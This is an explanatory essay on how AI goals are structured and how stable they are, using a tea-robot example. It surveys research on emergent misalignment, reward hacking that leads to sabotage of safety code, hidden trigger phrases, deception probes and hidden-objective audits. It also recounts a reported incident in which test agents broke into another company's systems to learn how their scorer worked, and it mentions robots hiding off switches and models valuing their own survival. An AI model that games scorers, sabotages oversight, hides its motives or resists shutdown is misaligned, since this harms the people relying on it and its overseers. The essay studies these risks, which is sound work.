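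A threshold for the probability of success doesn't restrict how the robot reaches it. If putting the cup on the table has a 95% chance of success and strapping it to the father's hand has a 99.5% chance, a threshold of 99% rules out the table and allows the strap. A threshold of 90% allows both, so the designer also needs a rule favouring the plan that disturbs people least.

The robot also must not tamper with its probability estimate. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to increase an internal count of its wins, so it can change the number without playing chess. A tea robot whose goal was a high confidence reading could do the same. Its goal should be about tea, and it should use the reading only to decide when to stop.

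Many worthwhile goals have no natural end. A machine told to "look after my father" would have to keep doing so for as long as he lived. A designer could divide the goal into daily tasks that each finish, but some part of the system must keep creating those tasks, and that part would be acting on a standing goal or drive.

### Working out what a vague goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine with a vague goal would have to work out what the goal means, and that this might lead it to behave ethically. Even "maximize paperclips" is vague, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn its goal.

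Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by filling in a vague one so that it coheres with everything else the machine believes and wants. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal, but if it changes without a reason, it hasn't learned anything. Coherence can guide the machine's reasoning, but he thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself. He compares the process to satisfying many weighted constraints at once, which is close to Loosemore's relaxation.

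Petersen then extends coherence through time, since a machine that plans ahead has to cooperate with its future selves. Software is easy to copy and rewrite, so there may be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goal. The machine will want its successors to respect its goals, and Petersen argues that it should see itself as a successor of its human designers. It would then ask what they wanted paperclips for, and make useful ones. Its designers also inherited their goals from other people, so it would end up looking for a policy that fits everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

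The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's successors back to its designers. A machine that wants paperclips gets more of them by making its successors share its goal, but it gains nothing comparable by adopting its predecessors' goals unless it already cares what they wanted. Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximize suffering.

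Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, partly because many claims would all have to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would all hold about 30% of the time. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to interpret and people "would still be in serious trouble".

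That exception creates a dilemma for anyone who favours explicit goals. "A cup of tea stands within his reach" is easy for an engineer to check, but it gives the robot no reason to consider what the tea is for. "Look after my father" does, but an engineer can't easily predict what the robot will conclude.

### Where each danger comes from

Loosemore treats the stack, the maximizer and the literal-minded machine as one design, but the dangers have different sources and different remedies.

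| What the robot does | Main source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to make the father drink after he has fallen asleep | A strict stack, which attends only to the newest goal | Let new information reopen older decisions |
| Keeps fetching tea after he has asked for coffee | A stack that doesn't recheck what its subgoals are for | Check the chain of goals before important actions |
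| Leaves a second flask, then a third | Maximizing | End the goal at a threshold, or charge for effort and disturbance |
| Hides its off switch | Planning ahead for any goal that needs the robot to be running; maximizing can make the motive permanent | Use goals that end, and keep the switch outside the planner's control |
| Drugs the father to make him smile | A wrongly stated goal | Refer to what the daughter meant, and get her approval first |

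The dopamine drip scenario requires a wrongly stated goal, and it becomes far worse if the machine maximizes that goal. A machine with the achievement goal "everyone has smiled today" might still drug people, but it would have no reason to continue tomorrow. The goal stack contributes little, since a maximizer with no subgoals could choose the same drug.

Replacing the stack with many weak constraints wouldn't remove the main danger, because constraints learned from the same pictures of smiling faces would share the mistake.

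## Whether many weak motives stay stable and can be checked

A diffuse system that starts with good motives also has to keep them. Loosemore expected that it would, because the motives would constrain one another. But they might merge into a single goal as the machine became more capable, or a small change might make many of them harmful at once. The machine's makers would want to notice either change, but they would have no list of goals to read.

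Nobody has built a swarm relaxation machine, so the evidence comes mostly from language models. Their motives, like those in Loosemore's design, are not written down anywhere, but the models differ from the design in ways that matter more for some of these worries than for others.

### A robot that pays to go in circles

Suppose the tea robot has three motives of equal weight, and decides between any two drinks by majority vote.

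| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve what he usually likes | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| Be quick | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
| Help him sleep tonight | Cocoa | Tea | Coffee |

When the robot's three motives vote, tea beats coffee by two votes to one, coffee beats cocoa, and cocoa beats tea. The robot's overall preferences are therefore circular, even though each motive ranks the drinks consistently.

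A shopkeeper could exploit this with what philosophers call a money pump. The robot arrives with a packet of tea, and he offers it cocoa in exchange for the tea and a penny. The robot prefers cocoa, so it accepts. He then offers coffee for the cocoa and another penny, and finally tea for the coffee and a third penny. Each round leaves the robot with the tea it came with and 3p less, so after a hundred rounds it has lost £3.

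Omohundro and Yudkowsky used arguments of this kind to predict that advanced AI would behave like a utility maximizer. A capable machine would avoid certain losses, they reasoned, so its preferences would be consistent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
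- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

If the prediction is right, conflicts between diffuse motives should disappear as a machine becomes more capable, but the motives could all remain. The robot can stop losing money to the shopkeeper if each motive gives three points to its first choice of drink, two to its second and one to its third. Every drink then scores six, so the robot is indifferent and won't pay a penny to swap. It still has all three motives, but now has a way to trade them off against each other.

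Loosemore's relaxation network also adds its constraints together. While its links and inputs stay the same, each state has one harmony score, so the ranking of states can't be circular. The money pump is therefore a weak reason to expect such a network to end up with a single goal. The greater danger is that the machine starts searching for whatever gives the highest total. A maximizer with a thousand terms in its utility function can still sacrifice one of them almost completely for a small gain in the total.

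### Why a capable machine might stay inconsistent

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, rejects the prediction itself. He points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. If the robot will pay a penny to remove any risk of scalding the father, whether one in ten or one in a billion, it violates continuity. This may be a foolish way to spend money, but each penny buys a little safety, so no trader can guarantee the robot a loss.

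Bales also doubts that a capable machine would make itself immune to money pumps. Company boards vote by majority, so a board of three can have the same circular preferences as the robot, and boards survive in highly competitive markets. To exploit the robot, the shopkeeper has to know its preferences and stock the right goods. He could more easily lie about what is in the packet, which would also work on a perfectly consistent robot. Consistency also takes computing power that the machine could use for something else.

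The machine may even have a reason not to build a consistent successor. A consistent successor to the tea robot could not keep all three of the robot's preferences between drinks. If it preferred tea to cocoa, for example, it would pay to swap cocoa for tea, which the original robot considers the worse drink of the two.

Bales's last objection is that the prediction rules nothing out. Someone could describe the robot in the shop as wanting cocoa at noon, coffee at five past and tea at ten past, in which case it spent its three pennies well. To predict what a maximizer will do, one has to know something about what it values. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that efforts to make AI more capable will probably push it some way towards consistency, especially where somebody is likely to take advantage of the AI.

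### Why goals might change or settle

A machine could have consistent preferences today and different ones next year. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many writers on AI risk imagine a machine whose outermost loop pursues one fixed goal. He called this loop a wrapper. It controls when the machine uses its skills at chess, planning or understanding people, but the machine needs those skills to carry out its tasks, since a goal such as maximizing paperclips contains no information about how to play chess.

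People have general skills without a wrapper. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. He agreed that a machine with a wrapper would protect its goal, but he found no explanation of why training would produce one.

One reply to the post offers an explanation using the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf, or the two might agree on a compromise and rewrite themselves to pursue it. Either way, a stable goal replaces an unstable one. Another reply predicts that learning systems will keep a wide range of values that depend on the situation. When such a system faces an unfamiliar problem, its old values may allow a new one but limit what it controls.

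The werewolf argument works only if each side of Alice cares what happens when the other is in charge. A relaxation network's harmony measures its present state, so a network that settles on quiet tonight won't act to stop itself from settling on noise tomorrow. It might do so if it could plan and one of its motives concerned the future, such as the father's health next year. A useful household robot probably needs both the ability to plan and a motive of that kind, so Loosemore can't rely on the network ignoring the future to keep its motives separate.

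### Consistent preferences and erratic behaviour

To find out whether language models have consistent preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 of them choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers put each pair in both orders, because a model might simply favour whichever option came first. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*):

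P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for tea is 0.6 higher than for coffee and the two variances add up to 1, the model picks tea 73% of the time.

Larger models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also found disturbing cases in which a model valued its own existence above human wellbeing.

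These results show that training can produce consistent preferences that nobody programmed. The models still may not have a single goal, because a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes can reflect dozens of separate concerns. Answering "A" or "B" is also much easier than acting on the answer for hours.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail at longer tasks. They divided each model's error into two parts:

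error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose one robot always brings the four o'clock tea three minutes late, and another brings it three minutes early half the time and three minutes late the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first robot's incoherence is 0 because its error is all bias, and the second's is 1 because its error is all variance. A machine that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first robot.

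They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at most of them. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficult questions take longer, which explains only part of this pattern. On the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

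Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were at least as erratic, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model improves. If total error falls from 100 to 20 while variance falls from 50 to 16, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

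In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

The two studies are compatible, because a machine can rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then pursue the wrong goal more accurately, and bias could outweigh variance. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias, so better error correction would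 make a wrong goal more dangerous.

Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier. These models can reasonably stand in for Loosemore's design to show that a diffuse system can acquire consistent preferences without anyone coding them. But they are a poor guide to whether its motives would eventually merge, because a language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, while Loosemore's machine would keep learning and might redesign itself.

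### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6%.

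Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports.

| Extra training | Model | Misaligned answers to the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | GPT-4o | About 20% |
| Secure code | GPT-4o | None |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | GPT-4o | Almost none |
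| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | About 6% |
| Bad advice on medicine, money or sport | Qwen2.5, several sizes | Up to 40% |

The security-class result shows that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly put a flaw in a user's program.

The change to the model itself can also be small. Turner and colleagues produced the effect by adding fewer than 20,000 adjustable parameters to one layer of a model with about 14 billion.

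These experiments don't refute Loosemore's claim that a cosmic ray would almost never give his machine violent motives. The researchers trained the models with a procedure that searches for changes that fit the examples, and a random change of the same size would almost certainly not have such an organised effect. But Loosemore also relied on a great many constraints to block any hostile motive, and in the language models many constraints failed together.

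This can happen when constraints depend on the same thing. Suppose 900 of the robot's 1,000 constraints oppose shaking the father awake, and all 900 depend on the assumption "I am a helpful assistant". If a change reverses that assumption, all 900 will favor shaking him awake, and the net push will go from −0.8 to +1.0.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest in text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. GPT-4o's knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights, but much of its good behaviour seems to depend on which character it is playing.

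Developers can cause the same problem by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it cheated regularly, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The misbehaviour spread much less when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Like the security class, this instruction changed what the cheating implied about the assistant.

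### Whether good motives pull a system back

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, the model no longer gave misaligned answers in their tests. This fits Loosemore's picture of a "large global attractor", since the model returned to its old motives after far less training than the 6,000 examples Betley and colleagues had used to change them.

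*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) gives a mathematical account of such stability. Suppose that whenever the robot revises itself, it changes the weight it gives to quiet from *w* to 0.5*w* + 0.3. A robot that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, while one that starts at 1.0 goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. Both approach 0.6, the weight that a revision leaves unchanged.

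If each revision shrinks the distance between any two sets of goals by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revision leads to the same set of goals from any starting point. Goertzel proposes giving a machine the additional goal of revising itself in this way. He only sketches the proofs, and the theorem doesn't show whether 0.6 is a good final weight.

The robot in this example returns to 0.6 without help. GPT-4o recovered because people retrained it, and the experiments give no evidence that it would have recovered by itself. A swarm relaxation machine might not recover by itself either, because relaxation changes which units are active and can't repair a fault in the constraints. If a fault doubles the tea network's bias for "serve now" to 2.0, the support for serving is still 1.4 when the father is asleep, against 0.6 for keeping the tea warm, so the network reliably settles on the wrong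 action.

Training may also tend to settle on generally bad motives. In later work, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. They succeeded only by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became misaligned in general, which suggests that general misalignment was easier to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine.

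Repairs can also be incomplete. Ordinary safety training made Anthropic's cheating model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved as an agent. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model was safe.

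Language models are a good stand-in for Loosemore's machine for studying dangers that come from shared concepts, because any machine that learns general ideas such as "helpful" will have many constraints that depend on them. But they are a worse stand-in for a machine that has good motives from the start. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) compares the usual method of training a model on huge amounts of data and only then teaching it to behave to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. GPT-4o had learned to imitate many unpleasant characters before anyone trained it to be helpful. A machine that learned values from the start might not have such a character ready to adopt, though it would still need to understand cruelty to avoid it.

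### Reading a list and probing a network

An engineer can learn STRIPS's goals by reading its goal list. If the list contains "he is awake", she will see it even if she hadn't thought to look for it. In a network, she usually has to decide what to look for before she starts searching.

One common tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activity *h*ᵢ of each unit while a model gives honest and deceptive answers, then find weights *v*ᵢ that make the total

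score = Σ *v*ᵢ *h*ᵢ

high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research did this with the model Llama 3.3 70B. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones in their tests.

The researchers did not consider this performance good enough to rely on. Suppose a model gives a million replies and 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Even a real alarm shows only that the model is deceiving somebody, and the engineer still has to work out why.

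In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a model's hidden motive. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Searching the training data helped the successful teams, so the result doesn't show that they could have found the motive from the weights alone.

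*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that had hidden behaviours and did not admit to them. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the models from outside. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but less.

Examining a model's internals can still give an early warning of misalignment. The pattern that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o sometimes grew stronger when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. Minai expects this kind of analysis to remain indirect and incomplete, and thinks it may become infeasible in very large models that keep learning. He also objects that questionnaires like Mazeika's can miss values the researchers didn't think of.

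A language-model agent can have a written goal, but the network may not act on it. The agents that ran the investment fund drifted from their original goal while it was still in their context. The to-do list stored in an agent's scaffold shows an engineer only part of what drives the agent.

Loosemore's machine would probably be at least as hard to interpret as a language model, since its atoms need not stand for anything a person could name. But his plan to leave out selfish and aggressive modules assumes that motives come in identifiable parts. If they do, an engineer could check which parts the machine contains, though she still couldn't identify every motive it had learned.

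### Agents that pursued one end

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

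Unlike STRIPS, these agents had no top goal in their code. Their behaviour came from trained networks, yet hundreds of the agents worked towards the same end and broke into another company's systems to reach it. Any other motives their training had given them did not stop them, so diffuse control doesn't guarantee moderation.

The incident is weaker evidence that many motives merge into one as capability grows, because the agents were taking a scored test, which may have given them their shared aim. The incident also fits poorly with the idea that failures will mostly be erratic, since a mistake that hundreds of agents make together looks more like bias than variance. But about 500 agents did not join in, so the same circumstances did not always produce the same behaviour.

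METR could say only what the agents *seemed* to want. It had to infer their motive afterwards from what they did and wrote.

### How good the motives have to be

If nobody can read a machine's motives precisely, it helps if those motives don't have to be exactly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this possibility against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world people would find worthless.

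Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous if it optimized for them hard enough. But he thinks a safe machine needs a different kind of motive, one that makes it follow instructions and reject any chance to go rogue, for example by deceiving its makers or resisting shutdown. The tea robot wouldn't need a perfect idea of the father's happiness as long as it always refused to drug him or hide its off switch. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use.

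A machine that gets many opportunities to misbehave has to refuse very reliably. If it gets 1,000 opportunities and refuses each one with a probability of 99.9%, it has only a 37% chance of refusing them all. At 99.999%, the chance rises to 99%. This calculation assumes that the refusals are independent. The emergent-misalignment experiments suggest that they may depend on a shared idea of what kind of assistant the machine is, in which case many could fail together.

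Carlsmith lists other ways the approach could fail. A machine with some long-term goal might look for the nearest plan that doesn't violate its scruples. It might also behave well only while people are testing it. Strange motives make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on machines that are smarter than people and have alien drives to refuse power, and he wants any period of relying on them to be short.

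His proposal doesn't favour diffuse motivation over goal stacks. A refusal that must hold every time can't be a weak constraint. It is closer to the goals that Muraven wanted to make sacrosanct, and a designer could also add it to a goal stack.

Minai sets a lower standard, which he calls bounded alignment. A machine meets it if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" whom it affects. He argues that a generally intelligent machine needs autonomy, creativity and motives of its own to be useful, and that these also enable it to deceive and disobey. He concludes that people should expect no more of it than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

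He would meet this standard by making machines more like animals, so that they and people could understand one another, and by teaching them values in stages as their abilities grow. Loosemore hoped to leave out the dangerous motives, but Minai thinks that general intelligence requires a drive for self-preservation and that drives such as dominance-seeking grow out of it.

The comparison with people fails when there are many copies of one machine. Someone who does something unacceptable once every 10,000 days does so about once in 27 years. A million robots with the same record would do about 100 unacceptable things a day, and a shared fault might appear in all of them at once. Human societies also depend on nobody being vastly more capable than everyone else. Minai acknowledges this limit, writing that if machines become much more intelligent than people, people will have to live with the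 risk or hope that true general AI never arrives.
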